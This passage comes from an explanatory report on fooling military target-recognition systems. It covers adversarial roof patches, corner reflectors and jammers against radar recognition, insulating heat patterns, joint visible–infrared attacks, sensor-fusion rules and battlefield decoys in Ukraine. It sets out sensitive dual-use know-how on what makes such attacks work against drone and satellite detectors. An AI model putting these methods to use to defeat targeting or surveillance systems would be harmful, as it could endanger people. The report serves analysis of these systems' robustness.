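of ground on each side, about the width of an American football field. The printed patch was 4 feet, or 1.22 metres, wide. In a satellite image of that resolution it would span

1.22 m ÷ 0.3 m ≈ 4 pixels,

which leaves almost nothing of a pattern computed with 160 pixels on a side. The print was about 40 times smaller than the patch the software had tested.

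The drone saw finer detail than a satellite, so the mismatch in the desert was less extreme. Shrestha and colleagues gave their simulated camera an 84-degree field of view to resemble a common consumer drone. If the desert drone had the same field of view and a video frame 1,920 pixels wide, one pixel would cover roughly 11 centimetres of ground from 400 feet. The patch would be about 11 pixels wide from that height and about 43 from 100 feet. This fits the companion report's observation that the disturbance stopped above about 100 feet.

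Hartnett and colleagues also tested scale directly, using a satellite image in which a pasted patch fooled the detector. Shrinking either the patch or the image behind it to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect. They had tried to prevent this for one of their patches by resizing it at random during training, between half and twice its normal size, but it did no better outdoors. This result does not show that such training is useless, because even at half size the patch was 80 pixels, far more than the drone's camera is likely to have recorded.

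Height has a strong effect because apparent area falls with the square of distance. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated city, the typical vehicle covered 5,455 pixels from 20 metres and 694 from 60 metres. A better camera or a longer lens offsets this, so the number of pixels across a patch is a more useful measure than altitude. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at realistic surveillance distances, which would restrict them to stationary targets. This estimate extrapolates from a patch that was never computed for small apparent sizes, so it probably overstates the size needed. A patch with a few broad blocks of colour would need fewer pixels, but it would give the attacker far fewer values to adjust.

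### Colour, light and viewing angle

Printers change the pattern before the camera sees it. On the printer that Shrestha and colleagues measured, the typical printed colour differed from the requested one by 14.4 units on a standard scale where a difference of one or two is barely visible. The printed colours were also 46 percent less vivid on average.

Dull colours were probably not the only reason the RAND patches failed. When the team photographed its prints close up with a phone, the satellite detector falsely detected many objects in them, but none on a plain white wall. A phone picture of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no such false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that differences in scale and lighting were responsible. When they digitally pasted a patch into one of the desert pictures, it worked, so the desert background was not the problem.

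There is little evidence on how light affects the patterns. During the RAND test, the sun caused glare on the Jeep, which also threw up dust and passed behind trees. On the Australian street, the grey car's ratio was almost the same in sun and shade, and the white car was slightly better hidden in shade. In the car park, the blue car was the only one in shade and the best hidden, but it had scored lower than the others even before it had a patch, so the effect of the shade cannot be separated from that of the car.

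A camera directly above a patch on a flat roof sees the whole patch. From 70 degrees off the vertical, the patch appears squashed to 34 percent of its depth, because apparent depth shrinks with the cosine of the angle. Drones often look at vehicles from such angles, and the person who places the patch has no control over the viewing angle.

One pattern must also work in all these conditions at once. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this requirement weakens a patch against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate patch for each of 24 simulated images, the patches made the model lose 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed for all vehicles and viewpoints made it lose 6.5 percent, and a single patch that also had to be printable made it lose 3 percent. Pictures of a vehicle vanishing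 may therefore come from a patch fitted to that one picture, which a moving vehicle could not use.

### A print test with toy vehicles

After their simulations, Shrestha and colleagues ran a small physical test. They printed decals at reduced scale, stuck them to die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle from the same position with and without its decal. A model one twentieth the size at one twentieth the distance fills the same number of pixels as the full-size vehicle, so the method reproduces how large things look from the air, but not haze or the vibration of a drone in flight.

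The printed decals never succeeded. To work out what this implies, the team calculated the highest success rate that would still be compatible with zero successes in n trials. At the usual 95 percent confidence level the formula is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

and their bound of 13.3 percent corresponds to 21 trials. The simulated rate was 12.1 percent, just under the bound. If the printed decals had really worked 12.1 percent of the time, 21 independent trials would still all fail about once in 15 attempts at the experiment. The result leans against transfer to print without ruling it out, which is also how Shrestha and colleagues present it.

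The test was far too small to support conclusions about individual detectors. In simulation, the pattern's largest advantage against any detector was 2.6 percentage points, which would be only about half a success in 21 trials.

### Why the field tests disagree

Neither patch size nor a lack of knowledge of the target model explains why the RAND result differed from the Australian one. The RAND patch was larger, at 1.5 square metres compared with 1.0. The RAND team also tested every printed patch on all four models, including the model for which it had computed that patch.

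The best-supported explanation is that Du and colleagues computed their patches under conditions closer to those of the filming. They used photographs of the place where they would use each patch, taken from the same height, and computed the patch at its true size. Hartnett and colleagues used existing image collections, computed their patches at a scale very different from the printed one, and then flew two to three times as high. Even the Australian patch was much less effective on two cars in the car park than in the street, although the conditions changed much less.

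The gap is wider because the two teams measured success differently. Du and colleagues averaged scores, so a car whose score dropped from 0.9 to 0.67 counts as a partial success. Hartnett and colleagues looked for frames where the boxes changed, and a drop like that would leave the box in place. If Hartnett's team had filmed the white car in the car park, they might well have reported no effect.

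The conditions of the Australian test favour the attacker, but they could occur at a fixed site. An army that parks its vehicles in one yard, and knows roughly how high the enemy's drones fly and what detector they carry, could photograph the yard and compute a pattern for it. The conditions for a truck driving through changing terrain under unknown cameras are much closer to those of the RAND test.

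### Is one failed frame in a hundred enough?

Zhang and colleagues add an argument that would apply even to a very good patch. Surveillance drones record video, and a patch that fools the detector in 99 percent of frames fails in 1 percent. At 30 frames a second, the vehicle is exposed on average once every

1 ÷ (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds,

and they judge that sufficient for clever software to follow it accurately. If the errors in successive frames are independent, the calculation is sound. The chance of at least one detection is 26 percent within one second and 95 percent within ten, and within a minute detection is practically certain.

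Successive frames are not independent, however. In a thirtieth of a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre, and the camera, the sunlight and the pattern barely change. A patch that defeats the detector in one frame will therefore probably defeat it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector would miss the vehicle throughout 99 flights out of 100 and detect it in every frame of the other. The Australian results suggest some clustering of this kind, because the patch's effect depended so much on which car it was and where it stood. For the same reason, Shrestha and colleagues do not count repeated views of one parked vehicle as independent observations.

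The argument also assumes that the tracking software can use isolated detections, which many trackers discard. If a tracker required three detections in a row and errors were independent, the 99 percent patch would be exposed about once every nine hours. If a tracker did accept single detections, it would have to connect points that are far apart, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in the 3.3 seconds between detections. The software could easily do this on an empty desert track. In city traffic it might connect the points to the wrong car, and a weapon relying on that track would then follow a vehicle nobody had selected.

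Clustering can also expose the vehicle. A drone that circles for several minutes will probably pass through angles at which the pattern fails, and it will then detect the vehicle many times in a row, enough even for a tracker that requires several consecutive detections. So a detector is probably harder to deceive on video than in a single photograph, as Zhang and colleagues maintain. How much harder depends on how long the drone watches and how much its view changes, and the figure of 3.3 seconds doesn't account for either.

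### Transfer from one detector to another

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) tested patches for hiding aircraft from several detectors, including one-stage, two-stage and transformer-based models. Their software scaled each patch in proportion to the aircraft in the image. AP fell by up to 87.86 percent on the detector used to compute the patch and by up to 85.48 percent on a different one. These are the best results, so they show that a patch can transfer well between detectors but give little indication of how well it would transfer between an arbitrary pair. The team also tested printed patches using scale models of the scene, as Shrestha and colleagues did, but with a favourable result.

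Other results are much more uneven. Du and colleagues, reviewing work on ground-level cameras, report that patterns computed for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. Shrestha and colleagues computed one printable patch against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, then tested it in simulation on those two and nine other models. The figures below are percentage points above the size-matched control.

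| Model | Used to compute the patch? | Added failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | No | 59.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | Yes | 12.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | No | 1.7 |
| RetinaNet (detector) | Yes | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | No | 1.8 |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | No | 0.5 |

The patch reduced performance most on a model that was not used to design it, and had almost no effect on a larger version of the model it was built to fool. An attacker could not have predicted this from the models' names or families, so a pattern that works against every substitute model may still fail against the real detector.

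There is even less evidence on whether printed patches filmed from the air work against detectors they weren't designed to fool. Du and colleagues tested theirs only on the detector they had designed them against. Hartnett and colleagues also tested theirs on models they hadn't used to compute the patches, and saw no effect on those either.

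## Can radar and infrared recognition be fooled, and does combining sensors help?

The patches in the field tests were colour patterns for visible-light cameras. Armies also search with radar and heat cameras, which colour affects much less. An attacker has to change how the vehicle reflects radio waves to fool radar, and change the temperature of its surface or how strongly that surface gives off heat to fool a heat camera. Researchers have tried both, but they have attacked software that recognises targets in radar images only in simulation.

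### What a radar image records

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from a moving aircraft or satellite. The radar sends out pulses along its path, and a computer combines the echoes from successive positions as if one very long antenna had received them. The brightness of each pixel depends on how much energy that spot on the ground sends back.

Military SAR commonly uses a frequency of 9.6 gigahertz, which has a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. A coat of ordinary paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, so it barely affects how metal reflects these waves. Shape matters far more, and vehicles look bright in radar images because they have smooth metal surfaces and many right angles. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but Zhang and colleagues at RAND consider it too expensive to be likely on ground vehicles.

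Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud and smoke, but people need special training to read the images, so armies have a strong reason to have software read them instead. Because the images are hard to read, an attacker's alterations also don't have to look natural to an untrained viewer.

The cheapest way to alter a SAR image is with a corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles like the inside corner of a box. A radar wave that enters the corner bounces off the plates and goes back the way it came. Engineers measure the strength of an echo as radar cross-section, the size of an idealised target that would return the same echo. For a reflector with square plates, seen head-on, it is

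σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²,

where a is the length of a plate's edge and λ is the wavelength. With one-foot plates and a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, σ is about 520 square metres, close to the 500 that the RAND team gives for a reflector of that width. Doubling the edge makes the echo 16 times stronger. A small object can therefore outshine a vehicle on radar, whereas a printed patch a few feet wide shrinks to a few pixels in an overhead photograph.

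### RAND's test with one reflector per vehicle

The RAND team tested corner reflectors in simulation. It used a version of MSTAR, a US government collection of SAR images from the 1990s, that places ten types of military vehicle in larger landscapes. The team trained a detector to find each vehicle and identify its type, then added the simulated echo of a one-foot reflector to the images. It scored the detector by mean AP, which is AP averaged over the ten types.

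| Test images | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

A detection counted as correct only if both the bounding box and the vehicle type were right. The drop to 32 percent therefore includes both missed and mislabeled vehicles, so it doesn't measure how well a reflector hides a vehicle. The simulation also combined a reflector's echo in one radar band with vehicle images from another band, where the echo would be weaker.

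Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor tactical choice because the defender can retrain the detector and because a bright spot attracts attention. The second reason is stronger, since a bright spot usually means a man-made object, which simple software can find without a neural network. The defender may then send a camera drone to look. The retraining result covers only a reflector in the one position the detector had learned to expect, but an attacker could use several reflectors and move them. When the RAND team tried every position for three reflectors on a few images, the most damaging layouts put all three near a single vehicle.

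### Computing where the reflectors should go

An attacker usually doesn't know which direction a radar signal will come from. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *SAIPAS*, with US Air Force funding. A corner reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so they used four, each facing a different quarter of the compass. Their software calculated each reflector's echo, including the fifteen paths a wave can take between the plates. It then turned the echoes into a SAR image and added it to real MSTAR images of a vehicle. An evolutionary search then adjusted the position and tilt of each reflector and the direction of the whole set.

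The attack targeted AConvNet, a neural network designed for SAR images, which identified the vehicle correctly in 99.6 percent of test images. The fooling rate below is the share of correct identifications that the reflectors made incorrect.

| Reflectors, each 30 cm wide | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, at random positions and tilts | 7.4% |
| Three, computed | 40.7% |
| Four, computed | 69.1% |
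| Eight, computed | 82.2% |
| One, radar's direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, radar's direction known exactly | 99.2% |

The random layout is a good control because it has the same number of reflectors facing the same four quarters. Bright spots alone evidently explain little of the effect here. In the RAND test, an unoptimised reflector cut the score by 25 points, but it sat on the vehicle and the detector was much weaker to begin with. The teams also set the strength of the echo differently. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose a brightness for the reflectors, and they used half the peak brightness of a typical vehicle.

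The network can only output one of ten vehicle types, with no option for "no vehicle", so every success in the table is a wrong label, such as a tank labeled as a bulldozer. A wrong label does not hide a tank from an analyst, but it could protect one from a weapon that attacks only tanks.

In the main experiment, the attacker has a copy of the network and knows the radar's technical specifications. Layouts computed on AConvNet worked even better on another network, AlexNet, at 76.9 percent, but layouts computed on the other networks became less effective when moved to a new target. The simulation leaves out waves that bounce between the hull and the reflectors, and parts of the vehicle that would block the radar's view of the reflectors. The software may put a reflector where it obstructs a gunner's sight, and if the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors, someone has to realign them.

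Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition, even though much of the literature calls its attacks "physical". In one example, *SAR-PATT* (2025), they say the pieces of reflective material exist only in a radar simulator, which needs hard-to-obtain data on material properties. Lemeire and colleagues' own reflectors would be cheap to build, so the lack of a flight test leaves a gap in the evidence but doesn't suggest that such a test would fail.

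### Darkening a ship with a jammer

A transmitter could darken part of a SAR image by sending a signal that cancels some of a ship's echo. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) computed patterns for this purpose in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*. Their software subtracts a pattern from the ship's pixels and keeps the pattern's average strength proportional to the ship's brightness, so that the altered image still looks normal.

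On 100 test images, the pattern cut the average precision (AP) of a YOLOv5 detector from 97.9 to 37.2 percent. The detector missed 41.3 percent of ships, up from 4.0 percent without the pattern. False targets rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. A pattern computed to hide one ship might therefore endanger another, although the study does not report what these false detections contained.

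The team tested the pattern only digitally and did not build the jammer. It compared the pattern with three older patches, the most effective of which left the AP at 64.0 percent. But the software put the older patches at random places and the new pattern directly on the ships, so part of the new pattern's advantage may come from its position. The study also reports no test with the ships darkened evenly by the same amount, which would have separated the effect of the pattern from that of a dimmer ship.

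The RAND report raises a more basic objection to such methods. Modern jammers can record a radar's pulse and replay it in altered form, which lets them put noise or false objects anywhere in a SAR image. An army that could do this could fool people as well as software, so it would have little reason to limit itself to a pattern that fools only a detector. The best reply is that heavy noise reveals the jamming, while a slightly dimmed ship might not. Both methods require the jammer to track the radar very accurately, and matching a pattern pixel by pixel probably requires more precision than flooding an area with noise.

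### Patterns of heat

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which every surface gives off. The amount depends on the surface's temperature and on its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it radiates at that temperature. An opaque surface also reflects some of the heat of its surroundings. Over all wavelengths, the radiation that leaves it is proportional to

εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T₀⁴,

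where ε is the emissivity, T the surface temperature and T₀ the temperature of the surroundings, both in kelvin. Suppose a vehicle's side is at 37 °C and its surroundings are at 17 °C. Ordinary paint has an emissivity of about 0.95, so the side appears to be at 36 °C. Under a metallic film with an emissivity of 0.3 it appears to be at about 23 °C, although it is no cooler.

Most paints have a similar emissivity whatever their colour, so a colourful print at an even temperature looks almost uniform in a thermal image. Colour can still affect the image, because dark paint gets hotter in sunlight.

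Infrared patterns have usually been tested on people. Researchers have hidden people with small light bulbs, carbon heaters, warming and cooling pastes, insulation and low-emissivity films. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, out of sight inside clothing. The squares block body heat and appear black to a thermal camera. To place them, the researchers built a 3D model of a clothed person from infrared photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. Software then moved and turned the squares until the detector could no longer find the person from any side.

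The clothes were made and tested on people. Against the detector YOLOv9, the success rate was 80.11 percent indoors and 76.85 percent outdoors. Placing the squares at random lowered it to 26.53 percent indoors and 23.03 percent outdoors, so their arrangement accounts for most of the effect. The physical evidence for this attack is better than for any of the attacks on SAR recognition.

A truck would probably be harder to hide this way. Its engine and exhaust are much hotter than a person, and the heat has to escape somewhere, so insulating one panel may only move the bright spot. The pattern would also have to keep working as the truck warms up from a cold start over an hour's driving. Still, the clothing tests show that heat patterns can carry over from a computer model to the real world.

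### When two sensors disagree

Sensor fusion means combining evidence from several sensors before making a decision. In the simplest design, each sensor has its own detector and a rule combines their reports. An army that uses two kinds of sensor has to decide what to do when only one reports a target.

A hypothetical search area contains 100 enemy vehicles and 1,000 other objects that might be mistaken for vehicles, such as sheds and boulders. The camera system reports 80 percent of the vehicles and 5 percent of the other objects as vehicles. The radar system reports 70 percent and 10 percent, respectively. If the two err independently, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, the chance that both report a given vehicle is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

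| Rule | Vehicles found | Misses | False targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Radar alone | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Both must report it | 56 | 44 | 5 |
| Either report is enough | 94 | 6 | 145 |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all the false targets but misses almost half the vehicles. Accepting a report from either sensor finds nearly every vehicle but produces more false targets than either sensor alone. Requiring agreement, like setting a high confidence threshold, is safer for bystanders when a weapon chooses its own targets.

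The rule for combining reports also determines whether fusion protects against camouflage, and no fixed rule for two sensors resists both camouflage and decoys. Suppose every vehicle carries a roof patch that cuts the camera system's recall from 80 to 20 percent and has no effect on the radar. If both sensors must agree, the share of vehicles found drops from 56 to 14 percent. If either report is enough, it drops only from 94 to 76 percent. But accepting either report also means accepting a dummy tank that fools the camera and not the radar, which the agreement rule would usually reject. The agreement rule could also stop an attack on a boat whose paint and radar echo don't match.

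The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the sensors' errors are independent. Trees can block both cameras and some radars. If the radar missed every vehicle that the camera missed, the either-report rule would miss 20 vehicles instead of 6. Likewise, if all 50 of the camera's false targets also fooled the radar, the agreement rule would pass all 50 instead of 5. A decoy built to imitate heat or radar echoes as well as shape is meant to fool more than one kind of sensor.

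### RAND's advice on fusion

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND argued that attacks of this kind were limited to one type of sensor and that a system with several types of sensor would probably defeat them. A printed patch over a vehicle would not fool synthetic aperture radar (SAR), for instance. For systems that use only camera images, they suggested combining models that work at different image scales. A patch is very unlikely to fool all of them, and inconsistent results can prompt a person to review the images.

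However, they warn against settling disagreements by majority vote. Three sensors that each independently find 80 percent of vehicles would together find about 90 percent if at least two must agree. If a patch completely blinds one sensor, both of the others must report the vehicle, and the share found falls to 64 percent.

RAND's argument against voting relies on a road accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the official investigation that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify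 her correctly, and that one unusual case can defeat several sensors at once.

The accident supports the point about shared failures better than the point about voting. According to the RAND team itself, the car did not combine its sensors but relied on whichever one had made the latest detection. The team proposes a tracker that keeps a running list of objects and matches each new detection to one of them, even if the label has changed. Uber made a similar change, and US investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision. In a weapon, such a tracker could still follow the wrong object, because it can track an object steadily even if the first label was wrong. The RAND team bases its confidence in fusion on argument, as its report contains no experiment that tests an attack against a fused military system.

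### Attacks on visible and infrared detectors together

Some attacks now target two sensors at once, which weakens the first part of RAND's argument. Some teams have built physical versions, including clothes with low-emissivity film designed to fool both a normal and a thermal camera. Others use the link between a paint's colour and the heat it absorbs, so that one pattern alters both images.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents CamoShift, an attack on detectors that feed a visible and an infrared image into a single neural network. Such a network learns from examples how to weigh the two images and has no written rule for disagreements between them. CamoShift adds a patch that resembles rust, dried mud or another natural texture, and a program trained on pairs of visible and infrared images predicts how the patch will look to the infrared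 camera. The software also cuts the vehicle out of the infrared image, fills the hole with background and pastes the vehicle back nearby, so that the two images no longer show it in the same place.

They tested it on DroneVehicle, a set of paired drone images, with a fusion detector called COMO. The first column gives the AP after each attack. The second gives the share of cases in which the detector reported nothing at the vehicle's position, or at the position the software had moved it to.

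| Attack on COMO | AP | Vehicle not reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | not applicable |
| Random patch | 85.3% | 3.3% |
| UNIPatch, an earlier joint attack | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| CDUPatch, an earlier joint attack | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| CamoShift | 21.8% | 64.2% |

Patches computed on COMO also transferred well, with the vehicle unreported in 78 and 87 percent of cases on two other detectors.

Paint could not produce the full effect, though. The shift imitates a mismatch between the two cameras, which can arise when they record a moving scene at slightly different moments, and the attacker cannot control that. A hot object next to an insulated vehicle might have a similar effect, but the study did not test one. The patch's infrared appearance was also only predicted, and nobody printed the patch or filmed it from a drone.

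The team's tests of separate components better show what an army could do with paint. The basic patch, apparently without a matching infrared pattern, hid the vehicle from COMO in 32.3 percent of cases. Adding the predicted infrared pattern raised this to 53.1 percent, but making the patch look natural lowered it to 44.2 percent. Adding the shift then raised it to 60.2 percent, and a better balance between strength and disguise raised it to 64.2 percent. So in this digital test, a second sensor did not fully stop even the simplest attack, and a joint pattern without any shift hid about half the vehicles.

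These results qualify RAND's claim for visible and infrared cameras, which often sit side by side and view the target from the same angle at the same moment. They are weaker evidence about a camera combined with SAR. The radar may pass over at a different time and from a different direction, and an attacker would need reflectors that work as well as a patch that works. Using both is physically possible, but each has its own problems outside the laboratory, and both would have to succeed on the same vehicle.

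CamoShift's results also include an error that the AP figure does not show. The detector YOLOv8 missed the vehicle at its true position in 93.7 percent of cases. This includes 15.3 percent of cases in which it still reported a vehicle at the place to which the software had moved it, so it missed the vehicle at both positions in only 78.4 percent. An analyst would probably notice the real vehicle beside the detector's box, but a weapon that steered towards the box could hit whatever stood there.

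## How are recognition systems made to see false targets?

An army can make the enemy's software report a tank where none exists. It can build or paint an imitation, which also fools people. It can compute a pattern that a detector labels as a vehicle, although a person sees only coloured shapes. It can also produce radar echoes or heat like those of a real target.

Someone who builds a dummy tank does not need to know anything about the detector. A detector trained on photographs of tanks responds to features such as the hull, turret and gun barrel, so an inflatable with those features is likely to get a high score. It will probably fool other detectors too, because they also learned from pictures of tanks.

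A pattern of coloured shapes has none of those features. It exploits peculiarities in a network's weights, so software has to compute it. The software works as it does for a hiding patch, but it raises the network's confidence in a chosen class instead of lowering it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND cite a 3D-printed turtle whose computed pattern led an image-recognition program to label it a rifle.

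### Dummies that also fool people

Most of the evidence from the war in Ukraine concerns dummies that drew fire from human operators. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Press Herald, that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official said the dummies drew at least ten missiles within a few weeks.

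The Post's reporters saw photographs of the dummies, but the number of missiles comes from that one anonymous official. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed more hits on HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent. Hits on dummies could explain that claim, though Russia may have exaggerated.

Later claims come from people with an interest in the result. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*, the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars. In 2024 the commander of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy aircraft. A Russian Telegram channel published a video celebrating a Lancet drone's strike on a tank, and a Ukrainian officer then published one of himself laughing at the site. Legion Magazine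 reports that the "tank" was made of empty artillery-shell crates.

In the best-confirmed recent case, on 26 January 2026, a BM-35 attack drone from the Russian unit Rubicon hit a full-size dummy F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. Open-source analysts and Rubicon confirmed that it was a decoy, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon drone unit strikes decoy F-16 at Ukrainian airfield*.

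Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* describes the drone's video, which showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. Neither account establishes whether a person or software selected the target. Russian drones increasingly carry Starlink satellite terminals, so a pilot may have watched the whole flight. Ukraine also has real F-16s that can no longer fly, which the United States supplied for training. If Ukraine parked one as a decoy, neither a person nor a detector could reject it by its shape.

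In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video that appears to show dummy firing posts beside roads in occupied Ukraine. Photographs show pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniform and mock machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The likely aim is to distract drones that use machine vision, such as the American-made Hornet, but UNN says there is no reliable data on whether this works.

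The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in June 2026 that the operator of a Hornet drone selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, said a human authorises every strike. If so, a mannequin has to fool a person as well as the software.

Ukraine's government says its drone software can tell decoys from real equipment by geometry, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This is plausible for a cheap inflatable seen from close range, but the government gave no test results. None of these reports documents software selecting a decoy as a target without human involvement. The closest example is the 2020 US Army exercise, in which the software marked a tank that may have been inflatable.

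### Aircraft and submarines in paint

An outline painted on concrete is an even simpler decoy, but it imitates only the view from above. A satellite image from 29 September 2023 shows the outline of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, a Russian airbase, and a half-finished one beside it. Car tyres lay across the finished outline because Russia had also put tyres on its real bombers. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* explains that even limited high-resolution commercial imagery is enough to tell such an outline from an aircraft, and that radar images would show that it is flat. The outlines might still work against low-resolution satellites, or against missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with a stored one.

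To a missile approaching at a low angle, a painted outline of a bomber looks squashed, as a roof patch does, and lacks the raised fuselage and tail of a real aircraft. It also casts no shadow. Business Insider noted that four fighters painted at Krymsk airbase were bright white and had no shadows, unlike the aircraft parked nearby.

Russia used painted decoys widely. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified painted aircraft at Kirovskoe in Crimea and at least 12 other airbases, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. A satellite image in Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* shows a Kilo-class submarine in port next to a painted one. But Russian crews sometimes undermined the deception by landing on the silhouettes. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) shows an attack helicopter parked on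 a painted Su-30, and the ministry said such landings happened regularly.

The Aviationist says the outlines probably prevented some Ukrainian attacks, but doesn't identify any. The satellite images are good evidence that Russia painted the decoys, but they don't show whether a weapon ever targeted one.

### Patterns that only software mistakes for a target

Researchers distinguish a hiding attack, which makes a detector overlook an object, from an appearing attack, which makes it report a chosen object that is not there. *NaturalAE* (2020) credits these terms to earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. There is little research on appearing attacks for military images. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) notes that an attacker might make a detector of military vehicles miss objects, report objects that are not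 there, misplace their boxes or mislabel them, but it tests only attacks that make objects vanish.

RAND's study does not examine decoys either. Zhang and colleagues describe them as one of the enemy's two options, but leave them for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Their conclusion that computed attacks pose less risk than academic research implies therefore applies only to hiding, the other option. They write that decoys remain possible against cameras, radar and signals intelligence.

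In *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) describe one of the few experiments aimed at creating false targets in overhead images. They used the MAR20 collection of aircraft images to compute patches that would cause both misses and false targets in YOLOv8 detectors. They report an average success rate of 78.86 percent, and over 65 percent when they moved a patch from one version of YOLOv8 to another. These figures combine the two kinds of error, so they do not show how often a patch made a detector report an aircraft where there was none. The versions of YOLOv8 are also closely related, so a patch transfers between them more easily than it would to an unknown military detector.

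Other experiments produced false targets as a by-product. Many false detections appeared within RAND's digital patches, and the jamming pattern meant to darken ships in radar images also raised the number of false targets to one per image. None of these experiments tested whether a drone would steer towards the false object.

Computer-security researchers have also studied false detections because they can slow a detector down. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, and a filter called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a digital pattern that overloads this filter with many phantom objects. The detector still finds the real objects, so users may not notice the attack for some time. A later attack, Groundswell, raised the number of candidate boxes in one detector from 101 to about 19,000, according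 to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

In the simplest version of the filter, which compares every box with every other, n boxes need

n(n − 1) / 2

comparisons. For 101 boxes that is 5,050, and for 19,000 boxes it is about 180 million. Real filters need fewer, because a box that the filter has already removed drops out of later comparisons. But a delay could still matter to a drone in its final dive, which needs fresh positions many times a second.

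Most of these patterns alter the digital image, so an enemy would need access to the drone's computer. Daedalus is an exception because it has been demonstrated with printed posters. It shrinks the false boxes until they overlap too little for the filter to remove them. An army using such a poster against drones would face the same problems of scale, printing and viewing angle as one using a roof patch.

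In one respect, however, a false-target pattern has an easier task than a hiding patch, because it can attract an analyst's attention even if it appears only now and then, while a hiding patch has to work in almost every frame of a video. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that works in 10 percent of frames produces three false detections a second on average. If a tracker required three detections in a row and the frames were independent, the pattern would still get past it about once every 37 seconds. Successive frames resemble each other, so the actual interval could be much shorter or longer.

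### False echoes and imitation heat

Radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, so a jammer that replays a recorded pulse late can put a false target at the wrong distance. *Jamming Detection in MIMO-OFDM ISAC Systems Using Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes a jammer that does this with a digital radio-frequency memory, a device that stores and replays signals with very little distortion. The extra distance is

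Δr = cΔt / 2,

where c is the speed of light and Δt the added delay. The division by two is there because a real echo travels out and back. A delay of one millionth of a second moves the false target 150 metres further away.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is harder to deceive, because the jammer has to send back the right echo for each position along the radar's path, or the false object smears across the image. If it does, the image contains a false target that both software and analysts may accept. Sun and Zhu (2023), in *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering*, write that traditional methods have difficulty identifying or removing such echoes. They propose varying the phase of the transmitted pulses and adjusting the filter that forms the image, to weaken the false echoes while keeping the real ones.

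The Telegraph found Chinese companies advertising inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems on Chinese and Russian trading sites. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), the makers say some models reproduce the original's heat and radio signals as well as its shape, and they sell shelters that give off heat as if equipment stood inside. These are advertising claims, unsupported by independent measurements. If they are true, the dummies could pass a fusion rule that accepts a target only when a camera and a heat sensor agree.

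### What decoys cost each side

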